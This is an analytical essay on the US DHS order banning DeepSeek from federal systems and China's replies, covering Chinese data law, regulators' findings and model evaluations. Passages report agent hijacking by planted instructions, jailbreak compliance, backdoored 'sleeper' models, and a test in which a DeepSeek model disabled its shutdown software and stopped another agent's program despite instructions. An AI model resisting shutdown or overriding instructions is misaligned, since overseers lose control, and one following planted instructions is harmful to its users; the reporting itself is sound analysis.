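The fullest direct quotation of Mao in English is in ABC News' *China defends DeepSeek after US ban of its AI from government systems* (2026), which carries the Associated Press report. Mao said that China "consistently opposes the overstretching of the concept of national security" and objects when governments politicize science, technology and trade, then promised to "resolutely safeguard" Chinese companies' rights. Only the Commerce Ministry alleged discrimination. Zhang paraphrases Mao as saying that China opposes "the US overstretching" the concept, but the ABC News and Xinhua versions don't include "the US" there. Mao seems to have stated a general principle and left the audience to apply it.

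Mao had made the same points in the same order in March 2025, when Reuters had just reported, citing unnamed sources, that the US Commerce Department had barred its employees from using DeepSeek on government-issued devices. According to *China opposes U.S. government's ban on DeepSeek*, a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN, Mao replied that China consistently opposes overextending the national security concept and politicizing economic, trade and technological issues, and that it will firmly protect the rights and interests of Chinese enterprises. CGTN doesn't quote Mao directly, so "overextending" for "overstretching" and "firmly" for "resolutely" are probably translators' choices.

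The two US measures differed far more than China's responses to them. The March 2025 measure covered one department's staff devices, and the public knew of it only through anonymous sources. The DHS order binds every federal civilian agency, extends to other companies' software, and comes with a written summary of risks. Mao could have addressed those specific risks in October 2026 but repeated the response from March 2025.

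The standing formula shows how Beijing classifies the order, and that the Foreign Ministry saw no need to raise its tone. It doesn't show whether the officials who drafted the response had read the order or found its reasons weak. The ministry's accusation may be right in some of the cases where it uses the formula, but the repeated wording doesn't help identify which ones. Mao's silence about data shouldn't be read as an admission, since neither version of the formula covers data.

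The Commerce Ministry had more room to elaborate, but it mostly added adjectives ("typical", "so-called", "discriminatory"). The arguments below are therefore reconstructions of what the two ministries would need to show.

### What DHS alleges and what it cites

According to ABC News, DHS alleges that DeepSeek's models "present multiple threat vectors". A threat vector is a route by which someone could do harm. Press accounts of the notice describe four:

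1. **Servers.** DeepSeek's are in China, where, according to DHS, the law gives government cyber and intelligence bodies broad authority to get into private companies' infrastructure.
2. **Accounts.** Signing up for DeepSeek's own service hands over personal information. DHS adds that DeepSeek may "digitally fingerprint" users, which means recognising a device by its technical traits.
3. **Prompts.** An official who wants a chatbot to summarize a memo has to give it the memo. Woollacott (2026), in *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, quotes DHS's fear that such material "could produce actionable intelligence on US persons and/or government programs".
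4. **Software.** The models themselves "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities", and DHS points to research that found critical vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's iPhone app.

According to Bot Mutiny, the order's footnotes cite DeepSeek's privacy policy, a House select committee report and an analysis of the iPhone app by NowSecure, a mobile security company. The privacy policy is the best evidence of the three because it is the company's own statement. EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) confirms that under the policy DeepSeek collects, processes and stores personal data in China. The committee is presumably the one on the Chinese Communist Party, which published a report on DeepSeek in April 2025 and is not neutral.

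EconoTimes notes that DHS does not allege that federal data has been breached or that Chinese authorities have accessed agency information. DHS describes nearly all the consequences as things that "may" or "could" happen.

The US may have stronger evidence than it has published. The law requires the Federal Acquisition Security Council to complete a supply chain risk assessment before anyone issues an order, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The council uses both public and non-public information, according to *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025), a post on the law firm Covington's blog Inside Government Contracts. DHS refers to the council's recommendation and "affiliated evidence" but doesn't set out that evidence in the summary of risks. Any unpublished evidence may be sound, but outsiders can't count it in the US's favor, and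 Beijing can't fairly assume that it doesn't exist.

### Is the security reason too thin?

The charge of overstretching might go like this:

1. A government overstretches national security when it restricts a company although no real security interest is at stake.
2. DHS has not shown that DeepSeek passed any federal data to the Chinese authorities.
3. Therefore the order overstretches national security.

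The second premise is true on the public evidence, but the conclusion doesn't follow, because a security interest can be at stake before anyone has been harmed. For example, an office manager who learns that a stranger has a key to the building is justified in changing the locks even if there hasn't been a burglary.

For DeepSeek's own app and website, DHS needs only two claims: that what users type goes to China, and that Chinese agencies could obtain it there. DeepSeek's policy supports the first. DHS asserts the second, and the Commerce Ministry's reply doesn't deny it. Other governments reached a similar view long before DHS did. The Korea Times notes that South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025 over data collection and possible leaks. The same month, Inside Government Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek*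 (2025) described executive action in Texas, New York and Virginia. Virginia's order barred DeepSeek's AI from state-issued devices and state-run networks. These decisions make it hard to maintain that no real security interest is at stake, although they are weak as independent confirmation because the officials had mostly the same facts.

The ministries have a better argument if "overstretching" also covers a measure that goes well beyond what a genuine security concern justifies. An agency could download a DeepSeek model and run it on its own machines, without a DeepSeek account and without its prompts leaving the building. The first three threat vectors would then not apply. Only the concern about the software would remain, and the vulnerabilities DHS cites are in a phone app that the agency wouldn't be using.

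DHS could fill this gap with two arguments. A developer can in principle train a model to misbehave when it meets a particular trigger, and a buyer can't see this by inspecting the parameters. A flat rule is also easier to enforce than one that asks thousands of offices to work out which copies are safe. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither appears in Bot Mutiny, which has the most detailed account of the order.

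The clause on products "developed using DeepSeek implementations" widens the gap between the order's scope and the security risk. Read narrowly, it covers tools that contain a DeepSeek model. Woollacott reads it more broadly, to cover any technology built with the help of the company's models. If that's right, an agency might have to remove a payroll program because a programmer who worked on it once asked DeepSeek to fix some code. A bad model can suggest bad code, so there is some risk, but the vendor can test that code like any other, and no part of DeepSeek is running in the agency's systems.

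The charge that the order overstretches national security is wrong about DeepSeek's hosted services, arguable about downloaded models, and quite persuasive if the third-party clause is read broadly. Neither ministry drew these distinctions. The Commerce Ministry demanded that Washington revoke all the restrictions, including those on hosted services, which are the best justified.

### What would show that security is a pretext?

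The accusation of politicizing concerns Mullin's motive, which Beijing cannot observe directly. But when a stated reason is a pretext, the measure tends to fit it badly, or officials drop the measure when it becomes politically harder to keep, or they depart from the usual procedure to get it through.

The order matches the security risk reasonably well, apart from the problems with downloaded models and third-party products. Washington's record on political bargaining is harder to defend. The administration held back DeepSeek's Entity List entry to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to OODA Loop's *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek*, a digest of the Reuters report. If officials thought DeepSeek dangerous enough to list, they put diplomacy ahead of security, which is politicizing a security question in the ordinary sense of the word.

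This is odd support for China's complaint, because politics made American treatment of DeepSeek milder, and Mao's charge would hold only if politics had made it harsher. The two measures also address different risks, so a government can bargain over one but not the other without contradicting itself.

Several departments had a hand in the decision through an interagency council. Under a 2021 federal rule published on GovInfo, a senior official from the Office of Management and Budget chairs the council, and its other members come from the General Services Administration, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, and the departments of Homeland Security, Justice, Defense and Commerce. Of these, only Commerce has promoting American industry as its core business. Anyone seeking the order for purely commercial reasons would have had to persuade the other members or get around them.

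Even if the procedure was orderly, Beijing has some grounds for suspecting the stated reasons for the order. In early 2026 the US defense department, which the administration calls the Department of War, designated the American AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk. Mondaq's *DoW and Anthropic Showdown Continues* reports that Anthropic sued on 9 March, and that a federal court in northern California found one designation "likely both contrary to law and arbitrary and capricious". A separate designation, under another section of the 2018 act that DHS used against DeepSeek, was still in force when Mondaq published its account. One judge's preliminary ruling therefore suggests that American officials can misuse supply chain risk designations, which justifies asking for evidence in DeepSeek's case but doesn't establish that DHS's reasons are false.

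Bot Mutiny observes that the DHS order doesn't cite the September advisory on distillation. Mullin's order predates the advisory, so he couldn't have cited it, and the omission is weak evidence that DHS deliberately kept a commercial grievance out of a security document.

The best argument that the security rationale is a pretext comes from Ma Jihua, a telecommunications analyst whom Zhang interviewed for Global Times. Ma argues that Washington is countering Chinese open-source models in three coordinated ways: measures against distillation, open-source models of its own, and steadily higher compliance costs and political risks for American companies that use Chinese models. He puts government procurement bans in the third group, along with defence supply chain restrictions and congressional investigations.

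Most of these pieces clearly exist, but it is uncertain whether they were coordinated. They could also exist because many officials distrusted Chinese AI for their own separate reasons, and neither Ma nor the ministries provide a document or official statement that would distinguish the two possibilities. Mixed motives seem most likely, since an official can want to protect federal data and also be pleased that an American company gets the contract. The charge of politicizing would then be partly true, but the security reason would be no stronger or weaker.

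### Nationality or jurisdiction

DHS's main argument depends on which government can compel DeepSeek to hand over data, which is not quite the same as DeepSeek's nationality. Its reasoning about servers would apply equally to a Canadian company running an identical service from Hangzhou. That reasoning would not apply to DeepSeek's model on a server in Virginia run by an American company, but the order still would. The charge of discrimination has some merit here, because the order covers the model based on who made it. DHS might answer that Chinese authorities have power over a Chinese developer as well as over a server in China. It would then need to explain what the developer could do through a model it has already published.

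The act's history doesn't suggest a law aimed at China. Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces it to a 2017 DHS directive that barred agencies from using the products of Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company. The first order under the act was against Acronis, a Swiss company. Although these companies are all foreign, officials have also used the act against an American one, Anthropic, but that designation reflects poorly on the act.

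The order doesn't cover Alibaba or Moonshot AI, which also weakens the ministry's accusation that Washington is discriminating against "Chinese AI companies". The accusation much better describes the bills that Inside Government Contracts found in Georgia and Kansas in early 2025, which would have banned DeepSeek "and other Chinese AI models" from state-issued devices.

The order's omission of other Chinese companies is also a problem for DHS, because any Chinese company that runs an AI service from servers in China presents the risk that DHS describes. The order may cover only DeepSeek because the council reviews referrals case by case, each about a particular supplier, product or service, and DeepSeek is the Chinese AI company that American officials have heard most about. If so, more orders could follow, and a series that covered every large Chinese developer and no one else would give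 the ministry a much better case.

### Do trade rules apply?

A government restricts trade in the everyday sense when it chooses its own suppliers, since somebody loses a sale. Trade law mostly treats these choices differently, which may be why the Commerce Ministry cited no rule.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on goods, the GATT, requires members to treat imported products no worse than domestic ones, but it exempts what government agencies buy for their own use. The agreement on services has a similar exemption. Countries that want to open their government markets to each other do so through a separate treaty, the Agreement on Government Procurement. The United States is a party, but China, which applied to join in 2007, is still negotiating its entry, so the treaty doesn't require either country to open its government contracts to the other's suppliers. Even between parties,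 the treaty lets a government take measures it considers necessary for its essential security in certain kinds of procurement.

China's strongest objection is probably to the third-party clause. In 2016 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled against India for requiring companies that sold electricity to the government to use Indian-made solar cells. India invoked the exemption for government purchases, but the exemption didn't apply because the government was buying electricity and discriminating against foreign cells. The situation is loosely similar when a federal agency buys a document-search tool, because the agency is buying the tool and the order discriminates against the model inside it.

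A Chinese WTO complaint based on the analogy to the Indian case would be mostly symbolic. The Indian case concerned goods, and downloaded software may count as a service. DeepSeek gives its models away, so it isn't obvious what trade the clause restricts. The United States would invoke the general security exceptions in the WTO agreements, and it has long insisted that each country judges its own security interests. If it lost, it could appeal and leave the dispute unresolved indefinitely, because the Appellate Body has lacked the members to hear appeals since December 2019.

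### The same tests applied to China

China's Government Procurement Law tells public bodies to buy domestic goods and services, with some exceptions. In May 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China announced that products from the American memory chip maker Micron had failed a security review, and it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying them. In March 2024 the Financial Times reported on Chinese guidelines that steered government agencies away from computers with Intel and AMD processors. China added more procurement restrictions in June 2026.

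China's decision on Micron is the closest parallel to the DeepSeek order, since in both cases a security agency named one foreign company. China gave thinner reasons than DHS did. Its regulator cited serious risks to the supply chain of critical infrastructure but didn't publicly identify a flaw, whereas DHS describes specific routes and cites sources for some of them. It's also harder to see how a memory chip would send information to Washington than how a chatbot in Hangzhou receives it from its users. The Micron review began a few months after the United States imposed sweeping controls on chip exports to China, and many observers saw it as retaliation. The evidence about motive is circumstantial in both cases.

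The procurement law's preference for domestic goods is openly based on origin. China can defend it as an ordinary policy of buying at home, and the United States has had a Buy American Act since 1933. This is a fair defence of the law, but it does not apply to the decision on Micron.

None of this refutes the Chinese charges. If overstretching national security is wrong, it is wrong when DHS does it, regardless of how China's regulators treated Micron. But the comparison weakens China's appeal to principle. Both governments act as though a state may keep foreign technology it distrusts out of sensitive systems without first proving harm, and Beijing could no longer do so if it applied the standard in its reply to itself.

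Before the order, DeepSeek had more access to US federal offices than its American rivals have had to Chinese government offices. Chinese offices could hardly buy the leading American AI services, partly because China requires public generative AI services to register with regulators and partly because OpenAI and Anthropic have barred users in China. The American companies therefore bear some of the responsibility for this lack of reciprocity.

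### What the order costs, and who pays

The Commerce Ministry says the order harms Chinese companies, fair competition and normal commercial cooperation on AI. It gives no figures, and neither does DHS.

The size of the harm depends first on how much DeepSeek technology federal agencies were using, and no public count exists. They were probably using little, since agencies were already free to block DeepSeek and at least one reportedly had. Removing a downloaded model may cost DeepSeek nothing. The company released R1, its January 2025 reasoning model, under the MIT licence, which allows free commercial use.

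The experts in Zhang's article expect the order to hurt the American side most. Ma says it will substantially raise AI costs for agencies and contractors. This would be true if they relied heavily on DeepSeek or had no cheap substitute, but he offers no evidence for either. A vendor can comply by switching to another open-weight model, even a Chinese one, because the order names only DeepSeek. Global Times is a state newspaper, and the article quotes nobody who thinks the order is justified, so its confident claims about costs deserve some skepticism.

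Ma also makes the article's most convincing point, that the order may have limited impact on global adoption because people can download the models and run them independently. This is hard to reconcile with the ministry's claim of serious harm to Chinese companies, since the harm is modest if adoption continues much as before.

Xiang Ligang, head of a technology industry alliance in Beijing's Zhongguancun district, argues that restrictions on Chinese applications and hardware have backfired and hurt American innovation. Zhang illustrates this with Intel, which asked the Federal Communications Commission for an exception to a recent ban on foreign-made advanced robotics. Intel said it had "no proven domestic alternatives" and that replacing its machines would take years. The example shows that a broad ban can hurt the country that imposes it, but it doesn't apply well to DeepSeek, because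 replacing a language model is usually a much smaller job than replacing factory equipment.

Zhang's other evidence is a CNBC figure for OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to many AI models. Chinese models have handled more than 30 percent of the tokens (the chunks of text that models process) that US companies use there in every week since 8 February 2026, with a peak of 46 percent. This shows strong demand, but the figure covers all Chinese models on a single platform and leaves out companies that buy directly from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. It also concerns private business, which the order doesn't restrict. The figure is therefore useful for judging how much American business Chinese developers could lose if the order frightens private buyers, but of little use for judging what federal agencies will lose.

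Lawyers have described the burden on contractors more specifically than either government has, although most of their advice dates from the Acronis order. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, a law firm's guide for contractors, says the standard contract clause prohibits a contractor from supplying a prohibited product or using one to perform the contract. The contractor must check SAM.gov, the government's contracting website, for new orders at least once every three months. If an order might affect its supply chain, it must make a "reasonable inquiry" and report anything it finds. The interim rule that applied the act's requirements to contractors took effect on 4 December 2023, according to The National Law Review.

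The law is broad. According to Mayer Brown, it covers cloud services, telecommunications equipment, information processing on non-federal systems, and devices that contain incidental information technology. With AI, it can be hard to tell whether a product is covered. A contractor may buy a tool that a subcontractor built on a renamed model, which someone else had adapted from DeepSeek's. Companies that use no DeepSeek technology still have to pay someone to establish that.

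These costs fall on American suppliers, and they are also the most likely way for the order to hurt DeepSeek. Software companies with both federal and private customers could keep separate versions of their products with and without DeepSeek, but many would find it simpler to drop DeepSeek everywhere. Ma's remark about rising compliance costs and political risk describes this effect well, whether or not anyone in Washington planned it. The ministry is probably right that the order will discourage some ordinary commerce outside government, though nobody has published an estimate of how much.

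## The claim that Chinese AI is safe and controllable

In the first reply, the Commerce Ministry spokesperson says that China keeps AI "safe, controllable and reliable" (安全、可控、可靠). This comes close to claiming that DeepSeek's products are safe for American officials to use, and the ministry's objection to the DHS order would be much stronger if they plainly were. In the Chinese text, which 华尔街见闻 reprinted, the spokesperson cites the Cybersecurity Law and the Personal Information Protection Law as support, and adds that Chinese AI companies obey the laws of the countries where they operate.

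The English versions often included only half of this. Xinhua's English story kept the phrase "safe, controllable, and reliable" but left out the laws. China Daily's *China opposes US restrictions on DeepSeek* (2026) mentioned the laws without naming them and left out the phrase. Both are weaker than the original, because the phrase states an aim and the laws are the spokesperson's only evidence that China meets it.

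### What "controllable" means in Chinese policy

Chinese officials used the word "controllable" about foreign computers before they used it about AI. In May 2014, a year after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American electronic surveillance, China's internet office announced security reviews for technology used in important systems. Reviewers would examine a product's "security and controllability" to stop suppliers from illegally controlling customers' systems or collecting their information. The National Security Law of 2015 made it a national goal that core technology and critical infrastructure be "secure and controllable" (安全可控). A related phrase, 自主可控 ("independent and controllable"), describes technology that a foreign government can't cut off.

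The State Council's AI development plan of July 2017 called for AI to develop in a "safe, reliable and controllable" way, and Xi used the same three adjectives in a speech to the Politburo in October 2018. In AI policy, "controllable" refers more to people keeping control of machines. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023, for example, calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. But the older meaning is still in use. In an April 2025 speech to the Politburo, Xi said both that AI must be safe, reliable and controllable and that China needed "independent and controllable" AI hardware and software.

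The spokesperson probably meant "controllable" in the newer sense, since the sentence is about how China governs AI. In either sense, it matters who has control. A rental car with a tracker is controllable by the rental company, but that doesn't reassure a customer who doesn't want the company to know where she drives. DHS is in the customer's position. Its questions about DeepSeek are close to the ones Chinese reviewers began asking about foreign suppliers in 2014: whether the supplier could get into the customer's systems, and what it might do with the customer's information. By that older standard, an American agency could reasonably say that DeepSeek's website isn't controllable.

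### What Chinese law protects and what it lets the state demand

The two laws in the first reply impose real duties on companies. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, requires companies that run networks to secure them and keep logs for at least six months. An amendment in force since January 2026 added a provision for supporting AI research and monitoring AI risks more closely. Under the Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021, a company needs a legal ground such as consent to handle personal data, and people can ask the company to show them their data or delete it. Fines run up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of the previous year's turnover. The law applies to data that companies handle inside China, including foreigners' data, so on paper an American who types a question into DeepSeek's website has rights under it.

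China also regulates generative AI specifically. Interim measures of August 2023 require providers to train on lawfully obtained data, protect what users type and avoid collecting personal information they don't need. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must also complete a security assessment and register its algorithms. These measures apply to services for the public in mainland China, so they don't govern a copy of a DeepSeek model in an American office. They also give "safe" a political meaning, because providers must uphold "core socialist values" and keep out content that would undermine state power. A developer may therefore meet the Chinese standard partly by training its model to give answers that an American evaluator would count as faults.

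All these rules mainly restrain companies, whereas DHS is worried about the Chinese state. One of the two laws that the ministry's spokesperson cites in defence of Chinese AI, the Cybersecurity Law, even contains a version of the power that DHS complains about. It requires network operators to give "technical support and assistance" to the police and state security bodies in national security and criminal cases.

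Other statutes go further. The Data Security Law of 2021 requires organizations to cooperate when the police or state security bodies need data. It mentions "strict approval procedures" but doesn't require court approval. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires all organizations and citizens to support intelligence work in accordance with the law, and to keep secret what they learn about it. The Personal Information Protection Law applies to state bodies but exempts them from notifying someone when notice would impede their duties.

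Americans sometimes overstate these powers. *DeepSeek: A New Player in the Global AI Race* (2025), published by the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, describes the Chinese Communist Party as "authorized to access data from China-based commercial entities". The statutes give the powers to particular state bodies for particular purposes, and the intelligence law requires those bodies to respect citizens' rights. Outsiders don't know how often officials use the powers on AI companies. DeepSeek's silence proves little either way because of the secrecy duty.

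The Foreign Ministry gave a more direct denial in February 2025, after several South Korean ministries blocked DeepSeek. According to Global Times' *China has never demanded enterprises collect data illegally* (2025), spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China has never required companies or individuals to collect or store data "in an illegal manner", and never will. This denial doesn't cover demands that Chinese law permits, so it could be true even if state security officers were reading a foreign official's prompts. Guo also spoke only of collecting and storing data, while DHS is concerned that DeepSeek might have to hand it over.

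Beijing could fairly reply that other governments have similar powers. A 2018 US law lets American investigators demand data that American companies hold abroad, and in 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down a data-transfer arrangement with the United States, largely because of American surveillance powers. These examples show that China's laws are not unique. But an American agency has more reason to fear a demand from Beijing than one from its own government, just as a Chinese ministry would have good reason to keep its memos out of ChatGPT.

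Some American officials have alleged much more than a legal power. *Letter to Secretary Lutnick on Deepseek Opensource model* (2025), which a group of US senators sent to the commerce secretary that August, cites press reports that unnamed officials believed DeepSeek had "willingly provided" support to China's military and intelligence services and was sharing user information with Beijing's surveillance apparatus. This account is secondhand, and the passages of the DHS order that Bot Mutiny quotes contain no similar allegation.

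### Whether DeepSeek obeys the law abroad

The ministry's claim that Chinese AI companies obey local law is easier to check, and DeepSeek's record is mixed. CSIS's *Delving into the Dangers of DeepSeek*, from early 2025, lists Italy, Taiwan, Australia and South Korea as having blocked or banned the app on government devices. Such bans show that governments distrust the product but don't establish that the company broke any law, so privacy regulators' findings are better evidence.

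In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, why, and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. The authority found the reply wholly inadequate and ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data, a much broader measure than a ban on government devices. This shows a weakness in the ministry's assurance, because a company that obeys the law wherever it operates can still avoid a country's law by denying that it operates there, even when people there use its service.

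South Korea's case is more favorable to DeepSeek, which broke local rules at launch but cooperated once a regulator pressed it. The country's privacy commission had new downloads of the app suspended in February 2025. In April it reported that DeepSeek had sent data to companies in China and the United States without users' consent, and that the text of prompts had gone to an affiliate of ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. DeepSeek said it had used the affiliate to improve security and the user experience. It stopped the transfer of prompts, revised its privacy policy and made the app available again before the end of April.

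Berlin's data protection commissioner made the finding closest to DHS's argument. In June 2025 the commissioner reported the DeepSeek app to Apple and Google as unlawful because DeepSeek was sending German users' data to China. European law requires personal data to have essentially equivalent protection after it leaves the EU. The commissioner concluded that DeepSeek hadn't shown that it met this standard, and cited Chinese authorities' extensive rights of access to data held by Chinese companies. The commissioner had no American AI industry to protect and reached DHS's main conclusion about Chinese law a year before Mullin signed the order.

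All three findings are from 2025, and DeepSeek may have improved its consent forms and notices since then. Better forms can't resolve the Berlin finding, however, because it concerns where the data goes. In the privacy policy that regulators read in 2025, DeepSeek also reserved the right to share information with public authorities in response to legal process or government requests. Many American companies have a similar clause, but the authorities most likely to make such a request of DeepSeek are Chinese.

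### What the tests of DeepSeek's models found

A company can obey every privacy law and still publish an unsafe model. The US government's main tester of AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. On 30 September 2025 CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, which compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. DeepSeek has since replaced all three, so the results cover only its older models.

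CAISI tested the models for two security weaknesses, agent hijacking and jailbreaking. In a hijacking attack, someone plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent follow them instead of the user's. Agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the three models, were on average 12 times as likely as leading American models to follow such instructions. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details. In a jailbreak, the user words a request to get around the model's training to refuse. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

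Hijacking is the more serious problem for a federal office. An agency that gives an AI agent access to its email has to worry about malicious instructions in messages from strangers. It has less reason to worry that its own staff will trick the AI into helping with a crime, although that weakness could be dangerous in a product for the public. CAISI's announcement gives the hijacking result only as a ratio, so readers can't tell how often the attacks worked. A twelvefold difference could mean 1 percent against 12 percent, or 5 percent against 60 percent.

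CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models did. That December, CAISI (2025) used a related measure, the average percentage of party talking points that a model's answers agree with. It also expanded the set of questions, so the later scores aren't directly comparable with September's. This slant matters for official work such as summarizing events in Taiwan, but hardly at all for sorting invoices.

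Critics of the 2025 evaluation have good reason to distrust how it was presented. The announcement refers to "adversary AI" and quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Under President Trump's AI Action Plan, CAISI had to evaluate Chinese models and look for vulnerabilities and foreign influence. A tester with that assignment will tend to look harder for faults in Chinese models than in American ones. This does not show that the measurements were wrong, and CAISI also tested American models for comparison.

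The cost result in CAISI's next evaluation of DeepSeek suggests that the office doesn't exist only to embarrass Chinese companies. In 2025, CAISI had reported that an American model of similar performance cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best. CAISI's *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found that the new model was cheaper than its closest American rival on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI also chose its set of benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick the ones on which DeepSeek did badly.

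CAISI's 2026 evaluation, however, covered ability and cost but not security. It contains no results on hijacking, jailbreaking or political slant, so CAISI's security findings apply to models that DeepSeek has since replaced. CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind the best American models, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI reproduced one of DeepSeek's figures, and the estimates seem to differ mainly because each side used different tests.

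Independent testing by the AI safety organization FAR.AI has partly filled the gap. In *Security Stress Test* (May 2026), it reported that V4 Pro's safeguards against dangerous requests "collapsed almost completely" under deliberate attack. That suggests the jailbreaking problem of 2025 persisted in the new generation, but the test is not direct evidence about hijacking or Chinese access to data.

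The newest public results come from Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group whose core members come from Tsinghua University. In October 2026 it ran 34 evaluations of V4.1 Flash-1017, a DeepSeek model released on 17 October, two days before DHS disclosed the order. According to the Reuters report *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), the model did better than earlier V4 systems in several tests, including those on blackmail and access to dangerous tools. But when warned of an imminent shutdown, it disabled the shutdown software in 39 percent of runs. That fell to 2 percent when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In a separate long task, the model stopped another agent's program to free up memory, despite instructions to leave that program alone.

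A week after the ministry said that China ensures AI is controllable, a Chinese tester found that a current Chinese model fell short of that standard in some conditions, if "controllable" means that people stay in charge of the machine. The drop to 2 percent suggests that clear instructions solve most of the problem. Reuters gives no comparison with American models, some of which have also interfered with shutdowns in researchers' tests. The result therefore counts against the ministry's general assurance but doesn't show that an American model would be safer. It could not have influenced the order, which Mullin had signed in July.

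In a 2025 *Nature* article on R1, DeepSeek's researchers rated the model's own safety as moderate, roughly level with the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and acknowledged that jailbreaks could make it produce dangerous content. They said the model was safer when run with DeepSeek's risk-control system, which checks prompts and responses. Anyone who downloads the model gets it without that system and has to supply a replacement.

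### A DeepSeek model on an American server

Suppose the Department of Agriculture downloads V4 Pro, puts it on a server in Virginia with no connection to the outside, and uses it to sort public comments on a draft rule. The example isn't far-fetched, since CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud-based processors for its own evaluation. Some of the concerns about DeepSeek's service still apply to the copy in Virginia:

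| Concern | DeepSeek's app or website | Copy on a closed US server |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and account details reach China | Yes | No |
| Chinese authorities can demand stored data | Yes | DeepSeek has no data to give them |
| Flaws in DeepSeek's phone app | Yes, for app users | No |
| Planted instructions hijack an agent | Yes | Yes, but with less room for damage |
| Hidden behaviour trained into the model | Possible | Possible |
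| Politically slanted answers | Yes | Yes, unless someone retrains the model |

Anyone who submitted a public comment could hide instructions in it, so the hijacking risk doesn't depend on China. On a closed server, a hijacked agent couldn't send login details to an outsider, but it could still delete files or misreport the comments. The agency could limit the danger by giving the agent fewer permissions, as it should with any model.

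Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out. In 2024 researchers at the American AI company Anthropic trained models to act normally until a particular cue appeared, and found that standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. There is no public evidence that DeepSeek has trained its models this way. The closest finding came in November 2025, when the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote seriously insecure code more often when a request mentioned subjects sensitive to the Communist Party. In one case the rate rose from about 19 to 27 percent. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage, but an agency that used the code would have a security problem either way.

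Chinese law still matters a little here. The authorities can't make DeepSeek hand over data it doesn't have, but they could in principle press it to tamper with a model before release. They couldn't change a copy already in Virginia, so an agency could test one version thoroughly, keep using it, and check the file's digital fingerprint to make sure nobody had altered it. The agency could also modify the model. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors.

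According to Bot Mutiny, the DHS order covers self-hosted models, even though the department's reasons about accounts and prompts concern instances that DeepSeek hosts and the company's own applications. The wording of the 2018 act helps explain the mismatch. PilieroMazza explains that an order can bar either particular products or any good or service that a named "source" produces or provides. DHS chose the second option, though the act also allowed it to bar only the hosted service. The intelligence director's office likewise covered all of Acronis's products and services in its 2025 order, as Morgan Lewis notes. So the inclusion of self-hosted models may reflect how officials use the act more than any finding about those models.

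The broad rule against using anything derived from DeepSeek's work may be harder to enforce than a rule against sending data to DeepSeek, though DHS might defend it as easier. Udinmwen (2026) reports in the TechRadar article *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that third-party uses of DeepSeek are difficult to track. An agency can watch its network traffic for connections to DeepSeek's servers, but it usually has to rely on a vendor to find out whether the vendor's renamed model descends from one of DeepSeek's.

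The US government has also begun to set up a way to judge models one at a time. NIST lists an agreement under which CAISI will support AI evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, a federal AI platform run by the General Services Administration. CAISI could test a self-hosted DeepSeek model for hijacking and insecure code before an agency bought a product built on it. Testing can't exclude every hidden behaviour, so DHS could still decide that a Chinese model isn't worth the trouble when others are available. That decision would be defensible, but the risk is small, and DHS has a much stronger reason for keeping officials off DeepSeek's website.

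This example would have given the ministry better evidence against the order than the two laws did. A self-hosted model appeals to a foreign government because nobody in China controls it. DHS's complaint about the hosted service is that the Chinese authorities can access what the company holds. The ministry can truthfully tell anyone who thinks DeepSeek operates without security and privacy rules that China has them, but those rules don't prevent that access.

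## The denial of trade secret theft

In its second reply of 20 October, the Commerce Ministry responded to the US sanctions on five Chinese firms, not to the DHS order, although some news reports merged the two replies. The Chinese text, which 华尔街见闻 reprinted, doesn't mention DeepSeek or the leaders' consensus.

The spokesperson says Washington is hyping "so-called" trade secret theft and stigmatizing Chinese companies, and attributes the companies' rapid progress to research and investment. How well this answers the US allegations depends on what they were and who they were about.

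### The law behind the sanctions

The State Department acted under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which became law on 5 January 2023. As the law firm King & Spalding explains in *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), the act requires the president to sanction foreign persons who "knowingly engaged in, or benefitted from" significant theft of Americans' trade secrets, if the theft poses a significant threat to US national security, foreign policy, economic health or financial stability. The act also covers anyone who gave significant support for such a theft, firms that those people own or control, and the firms' chief executives and directors. The president must impose at least five of twelve listed penalties on a sanctioned company.

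The Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC, set out the five chosen in October in *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026). The heaviest freezes the firms' property and bans all transactions with them, except for importing goods. The others prohibit:

- loans of more than $10 million a year from US financial institutions
- foreign exchange dealings under US jurisdiction
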